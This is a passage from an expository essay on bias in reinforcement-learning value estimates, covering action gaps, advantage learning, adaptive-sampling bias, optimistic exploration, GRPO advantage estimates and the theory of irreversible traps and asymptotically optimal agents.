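The gap is therefore 0.1, and an agent that overestimates cake by slightly more than that will eat whenever it can. Its expected return is −0.1/(1 − 0.99/2), or about −0.2. The general limit on the loss from errors of 0.1 is 20, a hundred times as much. The agent loses so little because it eats only twice on average before it reaches the bad state, where it has no choices left to make.

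Bellemare and colleagues point out that −0.1 is the value of eating cake once and never again, but an agent that wrongly ranks cake first will eat it again at the next opportunity. Their "consistent Bellman operator" accounts for this by assuming that if an action leaves the agent in the same state, the agent repeats it instead of switching to the best action. Cake is then worth about −0.2, while abstaining is still worth 0 and remains the best choice. The gap has nearly doubled, so it takes nearly twice as large an error to mislead the agent.

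Small gaps are common when an agent acts many times a second, because it can correct a bad action almost immediately. The researchers tested their update, the consistent operator, on a simulated bicycle that the agent steered a hundred times a second towards a goal one kilometre away. The agent stored its values on a coarse grid and interpolated between the grid points. With ordinary updates, the early policies circled the goal forever, while the consistent operator soon produced policies that reached it.

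### Biases that leave the best policy unchanged

The consistent operator gives cake an incorrect value by design, but the agent still ends up with the best policy. Several other biases also leave the agent with the best policy.

The simplest harmless bias is a shift that is the same for every action in a state, like the 5 added to both estimates in the earlier example. The shift can be any size and can differ between states. Multiplying all the values in a state by the same positive number is harmless too, because it preserves their order.

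A shift in the value estimates can change which action looks best if it doesn't cover every action. In van Hasselt's roulette experiment, Q-learning overestimated the bets but not the payoff for leaving the table, so the player kept betting.

The shift also has to be in the finished estimates, or it will distort the values of other states, as in the corridor example. Potential-based reward shaping avoids this by changing the rewards in a way that cancels out. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run, the discounted extras are

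(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + ⋯ = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the total depends only on the starting state. Each Q-value in state s therefore falls by Φ(s), which leaves the order of the actions unchanged. In tasks that end, the final state's potential must be zero, because no later term would cancel a nonzero one.

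Suppose a cleaning robot with γ = 0.9 has a potential of 10 in the charging room and 0 in the corridor. Entering the room adds 9 to its reward. Leaving at the next step subtracts 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so going in and out gains nothing. If the robot stays, it loses 1 at every later step, and the discounted total of those losses is also 9. A plain bonus of 9 for each entry would not be cancelled in this way, so the robot could earn it repeatedly by walking in and out.

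Shaping and shifts can still affect which actions an agent tries while it is learning, even when the final policy is the same.

The last group of harmless biases comes from changing the update rule. Bellemare and colleagues call a rule optimality-preserving if, after enough updates, the highest value in each state converges to V\*(s) and every suboptimal action stays below it. Advantage learning, which Baird proposed in 1999, is an example in the form they give it. It makes the ordinary update to Q(s, a) and then subtracts

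α [ maxₐ′ Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ], with 0 ≤ α < 1.

The bracket is how far the action's current value falls below the highest value. It is zero for the highest-valued action, which therefore gets the ordinary update, while the other actions' values move down. In the end, the best action has its correct value, and the gap between it and each other action is 1/(1 − α) times as large as before. With α = 0.9, a gap of 0.1 becomes 1.

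Their theorem covers any update rule that never gives a higher value than the ordinary update and never subtracts more than a fixed fraction α < 1 of the current shortfall. Early on, such a rule can lower the agent's estimate of the best action's value, because the agent may have ranked another action first. The proof shows that this can't go on indefinitely, provided the agent can represent every Q-value exactly, as a table does.

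Early mistakes can slow learning. In a small chain environment in *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022), ordinary updates reached optimal performance at iteration 78 and advantage learning at iteration 138. Advantage learning at first favoured a larger immediate reward at the wrong end of the chain. Once both methods had found the optimal policy, the average action gap was 163.33 with advantage learning and 1.65 with ordinary updates.

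Neural networks don't satisfy the theorem's assumption, but the change seems to help them anyway. In tests on 60 Atari games, Bellemare and colleagues found that DQN scored significantly higher with advantage learning in 37 games and significantly lower in one. The median improvement was 8.4%. In one episode of Space Invaders, they found that advantage learning gave lower, more realistic value estimates. They suspect that larger gaps between action values reduce maximisation bias, which is strongest when those values are similar.

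The guarantee weakens for methods that also reward the agent for acting unpredictably, a technique called entropy regularisation. Iwaki (2025) proves in *Mirror Descent Actor Critic via Bounded Advantage Learning* that the values still converge for some of these methods, but the limit may be biased.

### A small average error can hide a disaster

Singh and Yee's theorem requires a limit on the error of every estimate, which training rarely provides. As Munos (2003) notes in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, most approximation methods choose the fit with the smallest average squared error, so limits based on the largest error have little practical use.

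Minimising the largest error can also lead to a worse policy. MIT's *Value Function Approximation and Policy Performance* (2004) uses the example of a queue in which the agent controls how fast customers are served. Under a good policy, long queues are extremely rare. Estimates that are accurate for short queues but far off for long ones may therefore give a better policy than estimates with a smaller maximum error, which can be moderately wrong about the short queues that occur almost all the time.

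This suggests averaging the errors over the states that matter. The MIT notes prove a theorem of this kind for state values that are optimistic, in the sense that one more exact update would not raise any of them. The expected loss is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the average error over the states that the greedy policy visits. But the agent has not yet run that policy when it is fitting its estimates, and the errors in those estimates help determine which states the policy visits.

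Other theorems allow the average to be over a fixed set of data and add a penalty for the mismatch. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration and Application to the Game of Tetris* (2007) gives a result by Munos for approximate value iteration, in which the loss is eventually at most

2γ C^(1/p)/(1 − γ)² · e.

Here e is the largest average error in any round of updates, and p sets the kind of average, with p = 2 giving the root mean square. The constant C, called a concentrability or concentration coefficient, measures how strongly the agent's actions can concentrate it in states that have little weight in the average. If C is 10,000 and p = 2, the limit is 100 times as high as with C = 1. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) stresses that such a limit means little unless C is known, and that C can differ between algorithms.

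In Farahmand's version, the coefficient is infinite if some policy can reach states that have zero weight. The theorem then does not limit the loss, however small the average error is.

Suppose a table holds a million Q-values and all but one are exact. The exception is an action worth −1,000 that the agent values at 2, in a state where the best action is worth 1. The average error over the table is only about 0.001, but the agent takes the disastrous action every time it reaches that state, and loses 1,001 by doing so. If the disaster is permanent, the agent can't make up the loss later.

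An underestimate of the same size could be almost harmless. If the agent undervalued the best action by 1,002 and the second best were worth 0.9, it would take the second best and lose 0.1. An agent that underestimates the best action loses only the difference between that action and the second best, while one that overestimates a terrible action can lose the whole difference between that action and the best. A greedy agent picks the action with the highest estimate in each state, so a single large enough overestimate determines what it does there.

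A large gap in value between the best action and a disastrous one may not protect an agent that has never tried the disastrous one. Here the gap is 1,001, so errors below 500 could never make the disastrous action look best, but there may be no data to keep the error that small. Checking the estimates against more data from the same source won't reveal the problem if those data also leave out the action.

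## Does further experience correct the bias?

An agent that keeps learning while it acts collects new data at every step, but its current estimates determine which actions those data cover. Suppose a greedy agent has two actions. It knows from long experience that the first gives a reward of 0.5. It has never tried the second, which always gives 0.7. If it initially estimates the second action's reward at 0.9, it tries the action, receives 0.7, and keeps choosing it because 0.7 is still more than 0.5. If its initial estimate is 0.4, it takes the first action, receives the 0.5 it expected, and keeps repeating that choice. It then loses 0.2 per step forever, a discounted loss of 20 at γ = 0.99.

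The size of an error hardly affects whether it lasts. An initial estimate of 50 would be corrected after one try, while an estimate of 0.49 would never be corrected. Large overestimates are usually more dangerous when an agent's estimates are fixed, but if the agent keeps learning in an environment where no mistake is permanent, underestimates are the errors that persist.

### The hot stove effect

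Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too. Learners that repeat whatever has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, and Denrell and March show that this bias is strongest against risky and unfamiliar options. They also find that slow, imprecise or forgetful learners are more willing to take risks and try new things, though such learners also stick with bad options for longer.

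The learner doesn't have to avoid an option completely for the effect to appear. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers someone who merely samples an option less after a bad start. The payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The learner takes k samples. If their average is above c, the learner takes h more, and otherwise only l more. The average of all the samples then has the expected value

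E[x̄₂] = −[σ√k (h − l)] / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] · exp(−c²k/2σ²).

The bias is −0.141 when σ = 1, c = 0, and each learner takes two samples, followed by ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative. About 59% of learners end up with a negative average, although the true mean is 0. The bias is proportional to the noise in this case, so at σ = 5 it is −0.705.

The bias arises because learners take more samples after a good start than after a bad one. If a learner's first two samples average +1 and it takes ten more that average 0, its estimate ends up at 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1 and it takes only one more, with a value of 0, its estimate ends up at −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but later samples dilute the bad ones less. Denrell proves that the average estimate is too low for any payoff distribution whenever a better start leads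 to a larger sample. If a worse start leads to a larger sample, the bias is positive. An inspector who orders extra tests only when the first results look bad will therefore rate machines too highly on average.

Denrell (2024), in a later version of the paper, points out that the bias can be significant at first but disappears as samples of an option accumulate. This does not help the greedy agent above, because it never samples the option again.

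A Bayesian learner gives less weight to small samples, and if its prior is correct, its belief is right on average over all the options it might face. This is because a rational learner can't expect its next observations to move its belief in a known direction. But Denrell proves that most learners still end up below the prior mean when payoffs and prior are both normal and higher beliefs lead to larger samples. With the sampling rule above and a variance of 1 for both the prior and the noise, the proportion is about 53%. Low beliefs rest on few samples, so they stay close to the prior mean. High beliefs rest on many samples and can be more extreme, so fewer of them are needed to balance the low ones.

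### Sampling, stopping and choosing

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result for learners that choose among several options. It assumes that a better record never makes an option less likely to be chosen, and that when the learner passes over an option, that option's record doesn't affect which other one it picks. Under these assumptions, every option's average is too low in expectation, unless its results have no influence on how often the learner samples it. For example, if a learner tosses two fair coins once each, then tosses again whichever did better, or the first coin if they tied, each coin's observed rate of heads averages 0.4375 instead of 0.5.

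Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, call the title of that paper misleading, because the result covers only an option and a stopping time fixed in advance. For a fixed option k, they give the bias at any stopping time as

E[μ̂_k] − μ_k = −Cov(μ̂_k, N_k) / E[N_k],

where μ̂_k is the option's average and N_k is the number of times the learner has sampled it. A learner that favours options with good records makes high averages go together with many samples, so the bias is negative. Someone who stops as soon as the results look good makes high averages go together with few samples, and the bias is positive. Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin until the first head and then reports the proportion of heads. The report averages 0.69.

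Choosing which option to report also biases its estimate upward, for the same reason that the highest of several estimates is too high. In practice all these effects occur together, and their combined bias can go in either direction. Shin and colleagues work out the combined bias for lil'UCB, an algorithm for finding the best of several options. The sample average of the option it reports is always too high in expectation, even though its sampling rule alone would make every average too low. In simulations the bias was larger when the best option was further ahead, because the algorithm then stopped sooner, with less data.

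So someone reading such a learner's records needs to know how the reported average was selected. It is probably too low if the option was named beforehand, and may well be too high if the option is the one declared best.

### When a greedy learner finds the best action anyway

A greedy agent can still correct its mistake if the action it takes reveals something about the one it avoids. Suppose the agent in the opening example knew that the two rewards add up to 1.2. After receiving 0.5 from the first action, it could infer that the second gives 0.7.

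*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) turns this into an exact condition for problems with finitely many possible reward functions. It defines a decoy as a false reward function that the learner considers possible, and whose best action is actually suboptimal but has the payoff the decoy assigns to it. A learner that believes the decoy takes that action forever, because everything it observes is consistent with its belief. In the opening example, the reward function in which the second action pays 0.4 is a decoy.

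If there is no decoy, the greedy learner's regret grows at most logarithmically with time, whatever data it starts from. If there is a decoy and the learner starts with a single noisy sample of each action, then with positive probability it chooses the decoy's action at every later step, so its expected regret grows linearly with time. The paper's lower bound on that probability can be extremely small, so some greedy learners may do well in practice for a long time.

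However, decoys are common. Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy learning fails in almost all problems where the expected reward is a linear function of the action's features. It can succeed when rewards are linear and the situation varies enough from step to step, because this variation takes the place of exploration.

### Optimism

Optimistic methods use the asymmetry by ensuring that any errors about unfamiliar actions are overestimates. The agent takes the action that could be best. It loses nothing if that action turns out well, and otherwise the action's estimate falls and the agent switches to another.

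The simplest method is to start all the estimates high. This works in the opening example, where payoffs never vary, but it can fail when payoffs are noisy. Suppose the second action instead pays 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, and the agent moves its estimate halfway towards each new reward. The estimate starts at 0.9 and stays below 1, so the first 0 the agent receives lowers it below 0.5, and the agent returns permanently to the first action. On average this happens after about three tries. A smaller learning rate makes a few bad results less likely to cause this mistake, but does not rule it out.

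Confidence bounds handle noise better. The agent adds a bonus to each action's average and takes the action with the highest total. In a simple version that Shin and colleagues describe, the bonus is √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) after n tries, where δ is a small number that sets how cautious the agent is about discarding an action. At δ = 0.01, the bonus is 1.36 after 5 tries and 0.14 after 500. An action that averaged 0.4 over 5 tries therefore scores 1.76, and the agent chooses it over one that averaged 0.5 over 500 tries, which scores 0.64. In many versions, the bonus also grows slowly with the total number of steps, so the agent eventually retries a neglected action.

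Nie and colleagues compared the two approaches on three options with means of 2, 1.5 and 1 and normal noise of variance 1. With lil'UCB, which uses confidence bounds, the bias in the best option's average soon approached zero. With greedy sampling, the bias levelled off below zero because some runs had stopped choosing the best option after unluckily low rewards. Both methods can leave inferior options underestimated. With confidence bounds this does little harm, since underestimating an inferior option still leaves it ranked below the best one.

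R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, extends optimism to environments with many states. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Until a count reaches a threshold m, the agent treats that action as untested, and in its model the action leads to an imaginary state that pays the highest possible reward forever. The agent follows the best policy for this model. If the policy soon reaches an untested action, the agent gains data about it. Otherwise the agent mostly stays with tested actions, for which the model is accurate, so it earns close to the predicted return, which is at least about as high as the true optimum. With 20 states, 4 actions and m = 50, the agent can try untested actions at most 4,000 times.

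In a reversible environment, optimism therefore comes with a guarantee about the losses along the way as well as the final policy. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer proved in 2010 that the regret of their optimistic algorithm UCRL2 after T steps is, with high probability, at most of order

D · S · √(A·T),

leaving out logarithmic factors. S is the number of states and A the number of actions. D, the diameter, is the expected number of steps that the fastest route takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. Regret here means the shortfall from the best long-run average reward. It grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. A hundred times as much experience cuts the limit on that average to about a tenth.

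The guarantee depends on the diameter D because the agent may have to travel back from states that optimistic value estimates led it to visit. If it can enter a trap it cannot leave, D is infinite and the guarantee is vacuous.

### Unlimited visits

Q-learning can find the optimal values without optimism, provided the agent never completely stops trying any action. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, attribute the convergence result for values in a table to a 1994 paper by Tsitsiklis. Karimpanal, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Balanced Q-learning*, state the usual conditions on the learning rate α_n at the nth update of an action in a state:

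Σ α_n = ∞ and Σ α_n² < ∞.

The first condition requires unlimited visits to every action in every state, and it lets the updates overcome an initial error of any size. The second makes the updates shrink fast enough for the noise to average out. A learning rate of 1/n satisfies both.

In a reversible environment with finitely many states, an agent that takes a random action with a fixed probability ε at each step will keep trying every action in every state. Its estimates become exact in the limit, but its behaviour does not become optimal, because it never stops taking random actions. In the opening example, an agent with ε = 0.1 takes the worse action on 5% of steps even once its estimates are accurate, which lowers its average reward by 0.01 a step.

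The agent can remove this loss by lowering ε over time, but it must not do so too quickly. If the probability of a random action at step t is 1/t, the expected number of random actions grows without limit, but very slowly. After a million steps it is about 14, and on average only half of those try the second action. If the probability is 1/t², the expected number never exceeds 1.65, and the agent may never try the second action at all. The convergence theorem describes only the limit of infinitely many steps, so it gives little indication of how soon a bias will go away. For agents that use neural networks, Lan and colleagues describe the known convergence results as limited.

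### Which direction of bias helps

A bias in the update rule can speed up or slow down learning. Lan and colleagues tested this in a variant of Sutton and Barto's example where going right earns 0 and going left leads to a state with eight actions, each with a random reward between μ − 1 and μ + 1. Going left is better on average if μ is positive and worse if μ is negative.

When μ was +0.1, Q-learning found the best policy fastest. Its overestimates drew the agent left, where it discovered that the region was good. Double Q-learning, which tends to underestimate, settled on a worse policy. When μ was −0.1, every method found the best policy, and Double Q-learning was the fastest. Double Q-learning's failure at +0.1 doesn't contradict its convergence proof, because the experiment used a fixed learning rate of 0.01, which leaves some noise in the estimates however long training lasts.

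Maxmin Q-learning, the method that the paper proposes, lets the designer adjust the bias. The agent keeps N separate estimates of each action's value, takes the lowest of them for each action, and uses the highest of these minimums in its target. Lan and colleagues derive the bias for the case where all the actions are equally good and the errors are independent and uniform between −τ and τ. For eight actions and γ = 1, their formula gives these values:

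| Number of estimates N | Bias of the target |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Q-learning) | +0.78τ |
| 2 | +0.40τ |
| 4 | −0.06τ |
| 8 | −0.44τ |

The table assumes errors of the same size throughout. In practice the estimates share the data, so each one becomes noisier as N grows. In the experiment, all the versions with N between 2 and 8 moved towards the best policy when μ was positive, though more slowly than Q-learning. When μ was negative, the versions with larger N learned faster.

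Karimpanal and colleagues explain the pattern by following the error of a single estimate. After m updates with learning rate α, a fraction (1 − α)ᵐ of the initial error remains. At α = 0.01, that is still 37% after a hundred updates. Estimates that start near zero are too low in a good region, where targets that are too high raise them sooner, and too high in a bad region, where targets that are too low bring them down sooner. The useful bias is the one that offsets the initial error, so an agent would already need to know a good deal about the region to choose it.

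One proposed method mixes the highest and lowest estimated values of the next state and adjusts the mixture during training. It provably converges, but to more risk-averse values than those of Q-learning, and these may not give the best return. Even unlimited experience does not remove a bias that the update rule reintroduces at every step, though it does remove errors caused by bad luck or a bad starting point.

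### Adding a constant to every reward

A designer can make an agent optimistic without changing its learning algorithm. If the task never ends, adding a constant b to every reward shifts every optimal value by b/(1 − γ) and leaves their order unchanged. But it changes how the agent's initial estimates compare with the true values. Sun, Han and colleagues show in *Exploit Reward Shifting in Value-Based Deep-RL* (2022) that the shift is equivalent to starting with different estimates.

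Suppose γ = 0.99 and the estimates start at 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the optimal values all fall by 100, so the initial estimates are 100 higher relative to them. Each action the agent tries then looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it tries those next. If the designer adds 1 instead, the initial estimates are 100 lower relative to the optimal values, and the agent prefers actions it has already tried. Sun and colleagues recommend the positive shift for agents that must learn from a fixed set of data and can't test their estimates.

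In the maze, the agent started in one corner and received a reward only when it reached the opposite corner. Q-learning learned faster with a negative shift than with either occasional random actions or a bonus for rarely visited places. The learned values were close to optimal once the shift was taken into account.

Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential-based shaping, with the same potential in every state. In a task that ends, this breaks the rule that the final state's potential must be zero. For example, if an agent earns 0.5 at each step and can end the task at any step, subtracting 1 from every reward makes ending it immediately the best choice.

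### Hard problems in language-model training

Developers often use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to train language models to solve mathematical problems. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward to estimate the answer's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the model's usual answer to that problem. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

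In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that scoring each answer against its group's average gives correct answers to hard problems too little weight. If all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Yang and colleagues therefore look only at mixed groups. Suppose the model solves a problem 10% of the time and writes eight answers. Every answer is wrong in 43% of groups. In the mixed groups, the success rate averages about 18%, so the baseline is too high. A correct answer in a mixed group has an average estimated advantage of 0.79, when its true advantage is 0.9.

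This bias may not matter much. Yang and colleagues themselves note that the average error is zero when all groups are included. *Le Critique* (2026) describes the bias as mostly harmless, because the estimate always equals (K − 1)/K times the estimate from comparing each answer only with the other K − 1. With eight answers, the factor is 7/8 for both hard and easy problems, and it acts like a slightly lower learning rate.

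Giving hard problems more weight did help, though. When Yang and colleagues reweighted the advantages by difficulty, a 4-billion-parameter model did 3.4% better on the hard problems of a standard mathematics test and about the same on the rest. Its average over five mathematics tests rose from 46.5 to 48.7. The extra weight on hard problems might have produced this gain even without a bias to correct.

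The original form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which has a much larger effect in the opposite direction. According to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), a single correct answer among 16 gets about 3.87 times the weight of a correct answer in an evenly split group. If the model reached the rare correct answer by guessing, training reinforces the guess as strongly as it would reinforce sound reasoning.

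Groups with no correct answer are a more serious obstacle. At a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight have no correct answer. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) points out that the model can then improve on such problems only through what it learns on easier ones nearby. This resembles the greedy agent's difficulty, since an answer that the model almost never writes has almost no chance to earn a reward. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that in one training run with four answers per problem, 69% of the logged groups gave no update, including those in which every answer was correct. The paper's remedy is to penalise every answer in a group with no correct answer, which pushes the model away from what it has just tried. The paper proves that this raises the chance of at least one success per group.

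### When it is rational to stop learning

*Rationally Biased Learning* (De Lara, 2017) shows that a lasting bias can result from optimal behaviour, whereas in the cases above it looks like a defect that better exploration would fix. Each day, a walker chooses between a long detour and a short path through grass that may hide a snake. A bite is painful but not fatal. The walker doesn't know how likely a bite is, and can learn this only by crossing the grass. De Lara asks what a Bayesian walker should do to maximise expected discounted return.

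The optimal policy switches at most once. The walker starts by crossing the grass and may later change to the detour. The detour gives no new evidence about the snake, so the walker never changes back. The switch can come only after a bite, because a safe crossing always makes the grass look safer. De Lara's Biased Learning Theorem covers the case where the snake is so rare that a walker who knew the odds would always cross. A walker who has to learn the odds either crosses forever and learns the true probability of a bite, or stops crossing with an estimate that is too high.

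Suppose the reward is 1 for a safe crossing, 0.8 for the detour and −99 for a bite. Crossing is worthwhile if the chance of a bite is below 0.2%. The true chance is 0.1%, so crossing has an average reward of 0.9 and beats the detour. But this walker is bitten on the twentieth crossing and now estimates the chance at 1 in 20, fifty times too high. On that estimate, another crossing has an average reward of −4, which is 4.8 less than the detour. Even if crossing then proved perfectly safe, the walker would gain only 0.2 a day from the next day on, a discounted total of 1.8 at γ = 0.9. Since this is less than 4.8, the walker is right, on that estimate, to take the detour and will go on taking it, losing an average of 0.1 a day compared with crossing.

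Economists had already proved that an optimal learner may never find out the true probability. De Lara adds that when the bad outcome is rare, the remaining error always makes the learner too cautious. The policy is optimal only for the walker's prior and discount factor, and a more patient walker has more reason to try again. At γ = 0.999, the possible gain from another crossing is about 200 instead of 1.8, which could justify the risk. But for any γ below 1, enough early bites will make the walker give up the path for good.

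## What if a mistake cannot be undone?

The walker who gave up the path through the grass could have gone back to it later. Suppose instead that an agent earns 0.5 at every step and can press a button only once. The button is good with probability p and bad otherwise. After the press, every reward is 1 if the button is good and 0 if it is bad. The agent cannot find out which kind it has before pressing it.

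If the button is good, the optimal policy presses it immediately and earns 1 per step. If the button is bad, the optimal policy leaves it alone and earns 0.5 per step. The agent doesn't know which case it is in, so all it can choose is when to press, if at all. Let w be the expected share of its time that comes after the press, with later steps counting for less if the agent discounts them. With a good button, the agent loses 0.5 per step before the press. With a bad one, it loses 0.5 per step after the press. Its average regret per step is therefore

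0.5 · [p(1 − w) + (1 − p)w].

The average regret is linear in w, so its minimum is at one end of the range. Never pressing (w = 0) gives 0.5p, and pressing immediately (w = 1) gives 0.5(1 − p). No policy can have a lower average regret than the smaller of these.

Making the agent more patient doesn't help, because it raises both the gain from a good button and the loss from a bad one. With p = 0.2, the average regret is at least 0.1 per step, which adds up to a discounted loss of at least 10 at γ = 0.99 and 100 at γ = 0.999. If the agent could release the button after one step, it would lose 0.5 once if the button was bad, an expected loss of 0.4 at any γ.

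*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a starker example, which it credits to Marcus Hutter. One action leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, and the other leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. The agent must pick one without knowing which is which. Whichever it picks, there is an environment in which its regret grows in proportion to time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no algorithm can guarantee a high return without further assumptions. An untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can't safely ignore it or try it.

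### Priors that no agent can learn

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, calls a prior unlearnable if no algorithm can bring the regret per step, averaged over the environments in the prior, to zero as γ approaches 1. The button with p = 0.2 is unlearnable in this sense because the average regret never falls below 0.1. More generally, Kosoy says that priors that include traps are usually unlearnable.

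Optimism does especially badly with such priors. An optimistic agent treats the untested button as good and presses it, however small p is. At p = 0.01, its average regret is 0.495 per step, 99 times that of an agent that leaves the button alone. The optimistic agent discovers a mistake as fast as it would in a reversible environment, but can no longer switch to another action.

Some priors with traps are learnable, though. Suppose the agent can spend one step, with no reward, reading a manual that identifies the kind of button. An agent that reads first loses 1 if the button is good and 0.5 if it is bad. At p = 0.2 its expected loss is 0.6 at any γ, so its average regret per step goes to zero as γ approaches 1. People often study a danger from a safe distance in this way. But according to Kosoy, even checking whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every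 case.

When a prior is unlearnable, the agent can still aim for Bayes optimality, the highest expected return given its prior. For the button, that means pressing only if p is above 0.5. Finding the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard in general, so Kosoy suggests, as a rule of thumb, being optimistic about uncertainty that the agent can resolve with little loss and pessimistic about uncertainty that it can resolve only with a large loss.

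### An agent that has to try everything

A less demanding goal than low regret is to act optimally eventually, whatever happened earlier. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this goal can be fatal. They consider agents that must cope with every computable environment, meaning any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Values are scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

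V\*(hₜ) − V_π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

Here hₜ is everything that has happened to the agent before step t. V\*(hₜ) is the value of the best policy from that point on, and V_π(hₜ) is the value of the agent's own policy.

The theorem also makes a "No Heaven" assumption, which means that in the true environment the agent's value never approaches 1 in the long run. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as lower rewards remain a non-negligible part of what it can expect. Under this assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove that with probability 1, any given event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent.

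To see why, suppose the agent tries some action seven times in a situation that keeps recurring, and then never again. Now imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one, except that the eighth try brings the maximum reward forever. Because the agent never makes an eighth try, it has the same experience and behaves the same way in both environments. In the second environment, the agent could get a value of 1 by trying the action again whenever the situation recurs, but its actual value stays below 1, as it does in the true environment. The gap never closes, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore make the eighth try, and by the same argument the ninth, and so on without end. Cohen and colleagues extend this to action sequences of any fixed length.

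Suppose the agent repeatedly encounters a recognisable situation in which some sequence of actions would destroy it with a probability of at least 1%. It will carry out that sequence infinitely often. Its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and its chance of surviving them all is zero. It can escape destruction only if such situations stop arising, so that nothing it does has a recognisable chance of destroying it. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. People and autopilots can almost always find some way to destroy themselves, and losing that ability would mean losing many other abilities too.

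Nearly the same theorem holds under a weaker criterion, which requires only that the gap vanish on average over time. Either the event happens, or the opportunities for it stop taking up a lasting share of the agent's time. The best-known agent that meets this criterion uses Thompson sampling. It draws one environment at random from those it still considers possible, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. If it can't rule out that some dangerous act would bring lasting paradise, it will eventually draw an environment in which the act does, and perform it. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) starts from this result and proposes that agents explore only by following trusted mentors.

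### Doesn't the agent already know a lot about the world?

Some readers objected that the theorem's standard is too strict, because the agent must do well in every computable environment, including ones where the laws of physics change tomorrow. People know that this won't happen, so they can act well without testing everything.

Cohen replied that an optimal policy for the true environment exists, and an agent could follow it if it knew which environment it was in. But people are very confident, but not certain, that the laws of physics will stay the same, and much less sure about most other things. Cohen thinks this ordinary uncertainty still forces a choice between risking destruction and giving up knowledge, and perhaps good policies with it.

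The objection does weaken the theorem. The proof relies on environments that change for no reason on the eighth try, and an agent that could rule these out might stop after a limited number of attempts, but one attempt is enough to fall into a trap. The button example has only two possible environments, both simple, and an asymptotically optimal agent still has to press the button, because otherwise it would earn 0.5 per step forever in the environment where it could have earned 1.

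The agent needs to be able to tell dangerous actions from safe ones before it tries them. People often can. Someone who orders an unfamiliar dish may not know whether they will like it, but can be confident that it won't poison them. In other cases, people remain unsure. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

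### Optimal from here on

The definition of asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current position. An agent that has pressed a bad button therefore counts as optimal, since every policy would now earn 0. In the button example, a policy satisfies the definition only if it is certain to press the button eventually. If p = 0.01, an agent that presses the button right away gives up almost all the return it could have had by leaving the button alone.

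Plaut and colleagues raise the same objection to some definitions of regret, which compare the agent with a better policy only in the states that the agent reaches. An agent in hell then has no further regret, since all its actions are equally bad. Likewise, a robot that has driven off a cliff adds no regret if it then acts as well as it can, but this is little help to the company that owns it.

Asymptotic optimality is a more meaningful guarantee in environments that allow recovery. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) calls an environment recoverable if an agent that follows even the worst policy for a long time, then switches to the optimal one, can still get nearly the value it would have had by acting optimally all along. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that in such environments, under some conditions on discounting, an asymptotically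 optimal agent's average regret per step goes to zero.

With a fixed discount factor, recoverability is a strong assumption. Suppose recovering from a mistake always takes ten steps without reward, and the agent otherwise earns 1 per step. At γ = 0.9, each mistake reduces the agent's value by 65%, no matter how late it happens. The loss shrinks over time only if the agent looks increasingly far ahead, so that ten steps matter less.

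### An agent that never dares to explore

A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't have to try everything. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this step never comes. With the prior they choose and γ = 0.9, trying the second action at the start, and taking the first from then on if the reward is 0, is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, it assigns a probability of 102/103 to the step never coming, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. The agent then does better to stop, even though the step may still come, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to keep trying forever.

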